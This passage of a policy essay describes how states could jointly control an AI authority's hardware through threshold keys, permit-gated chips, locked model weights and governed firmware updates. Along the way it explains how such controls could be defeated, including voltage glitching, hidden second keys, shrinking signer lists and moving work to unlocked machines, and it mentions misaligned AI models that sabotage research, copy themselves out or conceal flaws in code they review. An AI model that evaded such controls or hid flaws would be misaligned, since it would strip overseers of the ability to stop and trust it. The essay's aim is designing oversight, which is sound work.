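Even a perfectly run ceremony relies on numbers that someone chose beforehand. The threshold signatures described earlier use a fixed public value, B, which is usually a point on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and whoever chose a and b might have picked a curve with a weakness that only they knew about.

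The US government adopted a widely used set of curves as a standard in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a "seed" for each curve, and a hash formula turned the seed into part of the curve's equation. The formula kept the NSA from choosing the equation directly, but the agency could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve. It never explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. One of these curves, P-256, is an option in the published specification for FROST, so key-holding states might well have to decide whether to trust that curve.

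On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced the origin of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. People had searched for a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered using. An internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). This origin makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible.

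The suspicion was reasonable. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever picked the constants in a different American standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. The US standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014.

Rival governments are unlikely to accept unexplained constants from one another. They could use an elliptic curve whose designers set its constants by published rules that left them almost no choice. If the governments need new constants, they can create them the way they create a joint key, with every state committing to a random number before any state reveals its own.

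## Making the machines obey the keys

The states' key shares are useless unless the authority's machines stop working without a valid signature. Bellovin advised lock designers to block the one path that every use must take. In a data centre, that could be the circuits inside each chip, the connection that brings data to the chip, or access to the file that contains the model.

### Thousands of small locks on one chip

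Petrie's design puts the lock inside the chip. Because a stop signal might never arrive, the chip stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permits. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or sending data to the right part of the chip.

Petrie describes the process for a single block:

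1. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip.
2. Whoever controls the signing key signs a permit for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer calculates correctly.

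The random number prevents an operator from using the same permit twice. It is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion permits, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about one in 10²⁵.

The public key is part of the chip's wiring, so neither a captor nor the states can replace it. If thieves collect enough key shares to sign permits, every chip with that key will accept the thieves' permits for as long as it works. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. The states would also have a strong reason to renew their shares often.

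With many blocks, an attacker has to defeat every one without damaging the circuits around them, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating any one block, the chance of defeating 10,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

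This calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. But the blocks are identical and share any flaw, so one mistake in the circuit that checks signatures could expose all 10,000 at once, much as one decision by a voting bloc can supply several keys. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that resist attacks by quantum computers.

One of his designs uses no cryptography. Each block contains 10,000 secret random bits, and the issuer of permits has a copy. For each permit, the block picks 50 positions at random and checks that the permit contains the right bits. After 100 monthly permits, an eavesdropper has seen at most half of the bits and must guess about 25 of the next 50. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible guesses, and trying them all at one per second would take about a year. The states could use this design jointly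 by secret-sharing the list of bits and revealing only those that a block requests.

### Signing for a million chips

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing key, but he leaves the arrangement to others. He also assumes two permits per block per day, so a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion permits a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers could sign that many, but officials couldn't examine them. The authority's engineers might then suggest a server that holds the whole key and signs automatically, which would end joint control.

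A better solution would be to use a hash formula to combine the random numbers from a whole data centre into one short value, and have the states sign only that. Each block would also receive a proof that its number went into the signed value. With a standard method called a Merkle tree, the proof for one number among a billion is only about 30 hash values long. The blocks would need somewhat larger circuits, but each government could then review one request per data centre.

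The designers must also choose the signature type before anyone makes the chips. Petrie's main design checks ECDSA signatures, but FROST produces Schnorr signatures, so the states would need either a threshold method for ECDSA or a different circuit.

### A processor that controls the way in

Each FlexHEG encloses a chip with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe this hardware in *Part II* of a three-part study, which also includes Aarne and Petrie's proposals for updating the rules on these devices.

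In the strongest version, data and instructions can reach the chip only through the guarantee processor, which blocks them all unless it has a valid permit. The engineers don't need to know how the chip works inside, which makes this version attractive to states that distrust the manufacturer.

The guarantee processor can also control which chips work together. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The processors can encrypt this data and give the decryption keys only to approved chips. In one version, each processor must first get an outside body's permission to send data to a particular list of chips. If that permission needed signatures from six of nine states, nobody could assemble the chips for a large training run without those signatures, but individual chips could still do small jobs.

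Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The fast links between neighbouring chips, called NVLink, carry 900 billion bytes per second, so encrypting all of that takes 67.5 trillion operations per second. This is about 3% of the capacity of an H100, which can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second.

| What the device encrypts | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
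|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the general connection to the rest of the system (PCIe) | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| Traffic between neighbouring chips (NVLink) | 900 billion | 3% |
| Traffic between the chip and its memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |

Circuits designed for encryption could reduce this overhead. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an overhead of 1–2% would be acceptable ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. Encrypting the links between chips would therefore be acceptable. Encrypting the memory traffic would be harder to justify, but designers could avoid the need for it by putting the memory inside the enclosure.

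An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to catch a state cheating in secret, but it doesn't stop one that has openly seized a data centre. An off-switch needs an enclosure that detects an intruder and permanently disables the chip before the intruder can bypass the guarantee processor. The enclosure could do this by sending too much voltage through the chip or by triggering one-time switches built into it. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power.

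A false alarm would then destroy a working chip, a wrongful shutdown that nobody can reverse. Cooling is another problem, because a modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape the enclosure. One enclosure around a whole rack of chips would be quicker to design, but anyone who opened it, whether an intruder or a technician replacing one chip, could reach all of them.

The states also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They further suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which amounts to a 2-of-3 threshold inside the machine.

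*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the two designs. Petrie's blocks provide thousands of obstacles but have no protective wall around them. The guarantee processor has one, but it is a single point of failure. An authority could use both, so that a captor who got past the guarantee processor would still face the blocks.

### Locking the model instead of the chip

The states can also lock the model's weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips that encrypt the weights during training, so the trained model is unusable elsewhere without a decryption key. A multilateral body could control the key and require several parties to release it together. MacAskill's plan would need something like this to enforce its six-of-nine rule.

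Changing a small part of a model's file can be enough to lock it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a method that finds a small set of especially sensitive weights and changes them enough to make the model useless. The original values serve as the key, and restoring them makes the model work normally again.

Like any lock on the weights, both methods control whether a model starts but can't stop a copy that is already running. The states could require a new decryption each time the model restarts, but a captor could avoid restarting it. Anyone who can read the chips' memory could also copy the unlocked weights.

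Secure hardware makes copying harder. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can receive the key, run only an approved program and produce a certificate showing which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a secret set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute into an enclave. Neither side could see the other's material, and each could approve or deny every computation. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

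The company and the government effectively had a 2-of-2 threshold over the use of a model. This is encouraging evidence that joint control can work for a single task between willing partners, but neither partner was trying to seize the computer.

Running a model in protected hardware slows it somewhat. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on Nvidia's H200 chip, the protection lengthened the wait for the first piece of an answer by 38.3% when the input was short and by 11.2% when it was long.

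### Computing with weights that nobody holds

In principle, the states could keep a veto over a running model by each holding a share of its weights and computing on the shares without ever combining them. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. Suppose one of the weights is 13, and two states hold the shares 20 and 24, which add up to 44, or 13 modulo 31. To multiply the weight by 2, each state doubles its own share. One gets 40, or 9 modulo 31, and the other gets 48, or 17, and these results add up to 26, which is twice 13. Neither state has learned the weight. If either state stops taking part, the computation stops.

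Multiplying a hidden number by a known one is easy, but each layer of a neural network uses the results of the layer before, and those results must also stay hidden because they could reveal the weights. The states therefore have to multiply hidden numbers together and check whether hidden results are positive or negative. Both operations require them to exchange messages, and a large model needs an enormous number of these operations.

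Even very small models become slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports tests in which one small network took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 1.8 seconds with four. With five parties, the delay reached several seconds. These figures don't include the time messages would take to travel between countries.

Researchers are making the method faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the delay by about a quarter compared with the best previous system of its type when two parties jointly ran BERT-large, a 2018 language model. Each party still needed its own high-end graphics processor, and the two had to prepare new cryptographic material for every run. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more and must run once for nearly every word they generate.

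Nine governments therefore can't run an advanced model this way today, and certainly can't train one. They would do better to use a joint key to control when a model is loaded, and to control how long it runs by using chips that need permits.

### How close the hardware is to working

Ansari surveyed the research and rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones closest to joint keys got low ratings.

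| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable | Inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development | Chips take years to design and manufacture. |
| Guarantee processors in secure enclosures | Requires research and development | Strong physical security could take several years. |
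| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | No prototype exists. |

Ansari lists open questions about jointly signed training runs: how to manage the keys, who should sign, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, and how much delay the signatures would cause. Engineers already know a good deal about some of these from other systems, and threshold signatures run on ordinary computers today. But there is still no AI chip that can reliably enforce the result, and no political agreement on who signs.

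Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. An authority equipping only its own data centres could start as soon as the first suitable chips were available, perhaps after one to four years.

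The authority could use weaker locks in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers could probably change the firmware of existing chips to require regular authorization, or that engineers could replace the network card that connects each chip to the others. Intel set a commercial precedent by selling processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Ansari describes a similar proposal from the research organisation RAND, under which an AI chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. But a government that had just seized a data centre would have much more reason to break such a lock than a paying customer does.

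Treaty drafters are ahead of the engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches.

### What a determined state could break

Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the security of commercial processors, including the protected areas meant to keep secrets from the computer's owner. Some devices are much tougher. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest American rating for physical protection, none of which anyone had publicly broken, although someone had broken an older device from one of the same manufacturers. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around technical checks on AI chips until research makes substantial progress.

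A captor would also need time to unlock each chip. Suppose a government's specialists could unlock ten chips a day. They would need almost three years to unlock the 10,000 chips for a large training run, but only five days for 50 chips, which could be enough to run a stolen model. The lock would therefore protect much better against large-scale training than against running a few copies. The states should use the delay to stop the machines in other ways, such as cutting the power.

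A state with influence over a factory could have some chips made without locks, so it might not need to break any. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1% of the chips lacked a working lock, inspecting 300 would reveal at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 50 out of 100,000 chips lacked it, the same inspection would succeed only 14% of the time. Because sampling would probably miss a fraud that small, the states also need observers at the factory.

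### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should never have kill switches. He called a built-in switch a permanent flaw that owners could not control and that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found security flaws in that chip.

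Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers might avoid chips that the US government could turn off, but the security argument is serious. A threshold key would prevent someone who hacked a single government from stopping the chips, and a published design would let buyers look for backdoors. Neither would help if an outsider found a flaw in the lock that let them stop chips without any signature. Petrie accepts that his security blocks must not let anyone wrongly disable chips or steal data from them.

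Joint keys also do little for a country that doesn't hold one. A switch that requires six of nine foreign governments to agree is safer for that country than one controlled by Washington alone, but it is still under foreign control. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone so much power over them. Researchers have suggested sharing the power among several countries, but Ansari found that nobody had worked out the details.

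These objections are much weaker for an authority's own data centres. The authority would own the chips and its members would have chosen to install the switch, so no customer would be subject to a control it hadn't accepted. States could begin there and postpone the harder question of switches in everyone else's chips.

The US Congress is considering a much milder requirement in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which is meant to reveal whether anyone has smuggled exported AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose another method, such as periodic inspections, instead of requiring chips to report their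 location.

The American semiconductor industry's association resisted even these requirements, calling them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

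In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defence bill. His text (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) specifies that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch or physical changes to chips for location checks. It also exempts chips inside the United States, where MacAskill would put half of his project's computing capacity.

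The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. American law is unlikely to make chips with an off-switch standard soon, so an authority that wants them will have to order them specially.

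### Chips and models outside the lock

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Petrie's security blocks have to be part of a chip's original circuit, so they can't be added to any of these chips. A treaty could require owners to move their chips to monitored buildings or fit them with external devices, but this would only work for chips that inspectors could find.

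Old chips gradually become less important. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for the most advanced development about 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. This helps less if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, because an old chip could then do work that once needed several new ones.

New chips without a lock are easier to prevent for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. If the governments that control these companies cooperated, they could make the lock a condition of production. But a country that learned to make competitive chips by itself could leave the lock out.

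Copied weights are harder to deal with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Until then, the states should assume that a rival government might already have a copy of any model the authority has trained. Stopping the authority's own machines with the joint key would not affect that copy.

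A rival may be able to match the locked model without stealing it, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), these open models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Unless the treaty also restricts what others may train and publish, anyone with enough ordinary chips could soon run a model as capable as the one the states had locked.

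## Stopping software updates and redesign from removing the veto

Even if the keys control every chip when the authority's data centres open, engineers will soon want to change the software to repair a flaw or make the machines faster. After enough changes, the keys may no longer control anything important. A redesign is any change to software, hardware or organization that has this effect, intended or not.

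### Locks that change and locks that decay

If new software can replace the part of a machine that checks signatures, whoever approves the software can remove the veto. Nine governments could guard their key shares perfectly and still lose control to a manufacturer that can install firmware without asking them.

The states need a lock that can be changed, and they need to control the changes. If engineers built a lock that nobody could alter, nobody could repair it either, and attackers could take as long as they liked to look for a flaw. Its rules would also go out of date. For example, a chip that blocks training runs above a fixed number of operations gives little protection once developers can build an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many.

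They could lose their veto in any of these ways:

| What happens | Effect on the keys | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes the list of signers. | The states' signatures stop working, or someone else's start working. | New firmware also accepts orders from the authority's director. |
| The important work moves elsewhere. | The keys stop only machines that no longer matter. | The authority rents ordinary chips and runs its best model on them. |
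| A successor replaces the system. | The keys belong to a system that nobody uses. | A second treaty creates a new agency with its own data centres and no keys. |
| A supplier withholds updates. | The lock gets less secure until the authority gives it up. | A chip maker will repair only firmware that doesn't contain the lock. |

Moving work to a system the keys don't control is especially hard to notice, because every key and lock still passes its test. The system may also be replaced openly. MacAskill's draft treaty must be replaced by a definitive one by 2045 at the latest, and the governments that negotiate the new treaty will decide whether it includes any keys.

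### How a flexHEG accepts an update

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program that would let several parties jointly control the firmware of a flexHEG, the proposed security system for AI chips. The program works as follows:

1. It computes a hash of the new firmware, a number that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the firmware, ignoring any from a signer who isn't on its list or whose signature it has already counted.
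3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that signer's public key.
4. Once it has counted k valid signatures, it accepts the firmware. If it runs out of signatures first, it refuses.

Different updates can need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole firmware might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a setting within a fixed range. If that range is too wide, the smaller majority could use it to get around the veto. For example, if permits can last from one day to one year, it could choose a year, and the other states would have no renewal to refuse for twelve months.

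The list of signers and the number k are part of the software too. *Technical Options* acknowledges that an update can change who approves later updates and how many of them must sign. Suppose nine states have a two-thirds rule, so an update needs six signatures. Six states could sign an update that removes the other three from the list. Two thirds of six is four, so four of them could then remove two. Three of the remaining four could remove one, and two of the remaining three could remove the third. Two states would then control every machine, although each update had enough valid signatures when the machines accepted it.

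An attacker with physical access may not need signatures. They can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. On chips without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed.

### Defences and their gaps

Operators don't have to install an update just because the states have signed it. The states can put a minimum version number in each permit, so that a chip with older firmware stops working. Whoever signs the permits can then make an update compulsory.

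Rollback protection keeps an operator from reinstalling older firmware with weaker rules. The chip records a version number in secure memory and rejects any earlier version. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could still secretly delay an update until everyone else had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. Rollback protection could also make a bad update permanent. If an update removed the states' keys, the chip would not install the previous version, and a newer one would need signatures from whoever was now on the list. The states could keep a recovery version that every chip always accepts, but an attacker could install it too and exploit any flaws it had.

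A chip can also report its firmware version in a signed statement. The statement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, and it does not cover other machines that may be doing the same work. Aarne and Petrie warn that an operator may claim to have lost some chips, but this excuse would be less convincing in a data centre where the states had counted them.

A state can prove that it signed an update by producing the signature. To prove that it hasn't signed a conflicting one, it would probably need evidence from every device that contains its private key. Aarne and Petrie's signing device, which numbers everything it approves, could provide this evidence. But the device also runs software, and the states would have to agree on who may update it.

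Aarne and Petrie would like the rules to limit future rules, but doubt anyone could define precisely enough what it means for a rule to favour a particular state. Protecting a veto is easier, because a machine can count signatures. The states could put a permanent rule in the chip that no update may change the list of signers or the thresholds without all nine signatures. If a state lost its key or refused to cooperate, nobody could change the list. A threshold signature avoids some of this problem, because the states can re-share the key among new members without changing anything in the chip.

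Another option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. The simplest ratchet makes every update voluntary, so users install only what benefits them. This protects users from abusive new rules, but nobody can make them fix a security flaw or accept a restriction after new evidence of danger. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that has just had a serious AI accident. The first rules could forbid all large computations, and later versions could allow those that people had found to be safe.

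That ratchet works in the wrong direction for an off-switch, because each loosening could leave more work that the states cannot stop. The states would do better with a rule that lets updates add to what a shutdown order stops but never remove anything from it.

### One changed number in a firewall

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its NetScreen firewalls, which encrypt traffic between offices. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out what the code did by comparing dozens of versions of the firewall software.

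The firewalls produced their secret numbers with Dual_EC_DRBG, the American random number generator whose constants could conceal a backdoor. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. When its internal state is the number s, it outputs most of sQ and uses sP to calculate its next state. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can multiply the output by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

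This gives them the generator's next state, which lets them predict all its later output. The firewalls revealed 30 of the 32 bytes needed for the calculation, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try.

Juniper had adopted the generator in 2008 with a Q of its own. In 2012 someone changed Q in the company's source code, along with the answer that a built-in self-test expected. Those two changes transferred the ability to read the traffic from whoever knew the d for Juniper's Q, if anyone did, to whoever knew the d for the new one. Juniper distributed the altered software in official releases for more than three years. Checkoway and colleagues installed their own Q on a firewall they had bought and decrypted its connections, which confirmed that the attack works.

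The parties disagree about how much of this was Juniper's fault. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed intrusions "believed to have been carried out by a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", and said that Dual_EC_DRBG had neither caused nor aided them. It added that the company "does not and will not deploy backdoors". In *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, Senator Wyden's office describes the generator as an existing backdoor whose key someone changed, and complains that Juniper never publicly accounted for the incident. Two unnamed people told Reuters that investigators had blamed the Chinese government, but wouldn't describe the evidence. Schneier (2020) quotes their account in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* and comments that the story contains a lot of unsubstantiated claims.

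The generator made the intruders' work much easier once they were inside Juniper's network, though Juniper may be right that it didn't help them get in. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding secret access to a program that has none usually requires extensive changes, which people are more likely to notice.

The public key in an AI authority's machines is a similar constant, because whoever replaces it changes whose orders the machines obey. Testing couldn't reveal the firewall's new Q, since the output looked just as random as before, but it would reveal a replaced public key, because the machines would reject the states' next test order. A second, secret key added alongside the states' key would be much harder to find. If the firmware accepted permits signed with either key, every test with the states' key would succeed. The states could let a permit expire to see whether the machines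 stopped, but the holder of the secret key could avoid using it during the test, so someone has to read the code.

Aarne and Petrie suggest having two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, in a device that locks down if the two processors give different answers. If an intruder added a key to one bloc's firmware, the first use of that key would cause a mismatch and lock the device. However, an accidental bug in either version could also lock it.

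### A court that moved to other software

An institution can have good reasons to remove a government's control over its computers. In February 2025, President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. According to Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026), an article on an Indonesian blog, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

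Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the Court. This can be true even if Khan lost his account, since the Court as a whole kept its service. The blog also reports that Microsoft staff told the British parliament that the Court itself had switched off the account, and that the company later asked to correct this testimony. The Dutch press reported that Microsoft said the sanctions required it to end Khan's access. It is still disputed who closed the account, but the cause was American sanctions.

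The Court has since replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, who is under sanctions herself, called such preparations a "buffer". The Court also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid its staff months in advance.

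Changing software didn't free the International Criminal Court from American pressure. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which supplied cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) attributes such departures to fear of American sanctions. On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the Court as an institution, but allowed certain operations to continue for 180 days to leave time for a settlement (IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *US Imposes Sweeping Sanctions on ICC in Bid to Dismantle Tribunal* (2026) reports that the Court called this an attack on the rule of law. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the Court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them personally.

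If an AI authority depended on American software, the United States could use sanctions to shut it down alone, whatever threshold the treaty required. The authority would be right to end that dependence, and the other key-holding states should want it to. But a hurried move to new suppliers could easily remove the joint keys, by accident or on purpose, because everyone would have a good reason to approve the move quickly. The treaty should let the authority change suppliers but forbid it to move any work to the new machines until the states have shown that their keys can stop those machines.

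### Aircraft that depend on American updates

European governments had a similar argument in March 2025 about the F-35, an American fighter that many of them have bought. The United States had just suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and some European politicians and commentators asked whether it could also disable their aircraft remotely. The American office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it gave customers what they needed to maintain the aircraft.

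Critics replied that the United States didn't need a kill switch, because the aircraft depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help them recognize enemy radars. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said his country had to consider how predictable its allies were before choosing a new fighter.

Both sides can be right, because an F-35 without updates can still take off but gradually becomes less useful against an enemy whose equipment is changing. A supplier to an AI authority could have the same gradual power, and could use it to undermine the states' veto by offering security fixes only for firmware without a lock. The authority would then have to choose between machines that the states can stop and machines that are safe from hackers. Before buying, the states should therefore negotiate a contract that gives them the source code and the right to fix it themselves.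 Thiergart and colleagues warn AI companies that hardware security features take years to develop and that a customer can't gain influence over a chip maker's plans retroactively.

### A procedure for approving changes

Suppose that any three of nine states can order a shutdown. They could handle each update to the lock in this order:

1. The authority publishes the source code and marks every difference from the previous version.
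2. Each state's own engineers read the changes, turn the source code into firmware and check that the result matches the authority's file exactly.
3. At least seven states sign.
4. The authority enters the hash of the signed firmware in a public log. The machines refuse any firmware that isn't in the log.
5. The machines wait 30 days before installing it.
6. The states test their keys on the updated machines.

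An update should require seven signatures so that any three states can block it, just as any three can stop the machines. If six signatures were enough, the six states that opposed a shutdown could rewrite the firmware so that three signatures no longer worked. But any three states can also block a repair, so the rule should cover only the core of the system: the signature check, the list of signers, the permit clock and the code that controls connections to the outside. The authority could change other software more freely, as long as the core could stop that software.

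The second step needs a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. Without one, the authority could publish harmless code and install something else. A reproducible build wouldn't have caught the change at Juniper, because the intruders altered the source code. A reviewer looking at a list of differences might have caught it, since an unexplained new constant should stand out.

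The log and the waiting period protect against stolen key shares. If thieves signed an update, every government would see an entry in the log that it hadn't approved, and any three could shut down the machines before the update took effect. Eight signatures could waive the wait for urgent repairs, so any two states could still block the waiver.

The engineers who do the checking should work for the states, so that the authority can't dismiss them. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for the factories that would make flexHEG processors, with one person from each major bloc on site at all times. They also suggest locking the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, so that a representative would have to authorize any other design. This would help stop the authority from quietly ordering a new generation of chips without locks.

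These steps apply only to machines that the treaty covers. If the treaty names a particular data centre or model, it protects the states only until the authority replaces that data centre or model. The treaty should instead define the system by its tasks, so that it covers all computers, models and services that the authority uses to do its work, whoever owns them, and any later body that takes over that work. A successor should have no legal authority until the states have tested their keys on it.

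The states also need to notice when work has moved. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area where a company keeps its model weights. At a million bytes per second, copying out a trillion-byte model file would take more than 11 days. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which state employees could watch for at the door.

Baker and colleagues describe ways to check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all the computing its chips could do, such as measuring electricity use. To find hidden data centres, they suggest intelligence work, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

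Finally, the states should test whether their keys stop the authority's work and not just the machines they control. Suppose they shut down a fifth of those machines without warning, while the authority is using all its capacity. If all the work runs on those machines, output should fall by 20%. If it falls by only 5%, about three quarters of the work is probably running elsewhere. Spare machines could take over some of the load and make the drop smaller, so the states should occasionally stop all the machines they control for a few minutes. They should measure output from outside, for example by sending requests to the authority's models, and not rely on the authority's own figures.

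### When an AI writes the updates

An authority that trained the most capable models in the world would probably use them to write its software. Suppose each state employs five engineers, who can each review 1,000 lines of code a day. If every state reads everything before it signs, the authority can change at most 5,000 lines a day. A model that wrote 500,000 lines a day would give each state 100 days of reading every day. The authority would press the states to approve code they hadn't read, and might argue, perhaps correctly, that delay left the machines open to attack.

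Faster reading wouldn't be enough, because people miss bugs even when they know where to look. Juniper had said that a second generator disguised the output of the first, but a programming error kept the second from ever running. The laboratory that certified the software missed the error, and so did several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine.

Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat. Their draft standard allows only tested and signed code on the machines that handle the weights of the most capable models, and it requires experiments conducted by AI models to run elsewhere in confined environments. But the draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

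The states could cope by keeping the core very small and changing it rarely. Aarne and Petrie name seL4, an open-source operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, as a promising example of a component to build on. Five engineers could read that much code in two days. The model could then rewrite everything else any number of times, as long as the core stopped all of it when a permit expired.

For a core this small, the authority could also supply a mathematical proof that the code does what it should, and the states could check the proof by computer. Even if a model had written both the code and the proof, the engineers would only need to check that the proof covered the right claim. This would take care, because a proof that "the chip stops when its permit expires" would also hold for a chip that let the authority sign its own permits.

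States could use AI models to review the rest of the code, preferably different models from different developers. If they all used the authority's own model, any flaw it missed or concealed could escape every review. They should also keep old versions of the code and search them again with newer models. *Technical Options* suggests doing this with records of chips' past work, because anyone who secretly breaks the rules then has to worry that a better reviewer will find the violation later.

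People still have to review the core itself, so the treaty should limit how much of it the authority can change, perhaps to 500 lines a month. The treaty should set this number in advance, because a limit based on the slowest state's reading speed would let any government delay repairs by employing too few engineers.

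## Placing the computers so that host states can cut them off

A host state can cut off the electricity, network or fuel of a data centre on its territory. This in effect gives it a key that needs no cryptography and that no software update can remove. But its police can also enter and take over the machines, so the founders have to decide how much computing to put within any one government's reach.

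### Atomic plants on every side

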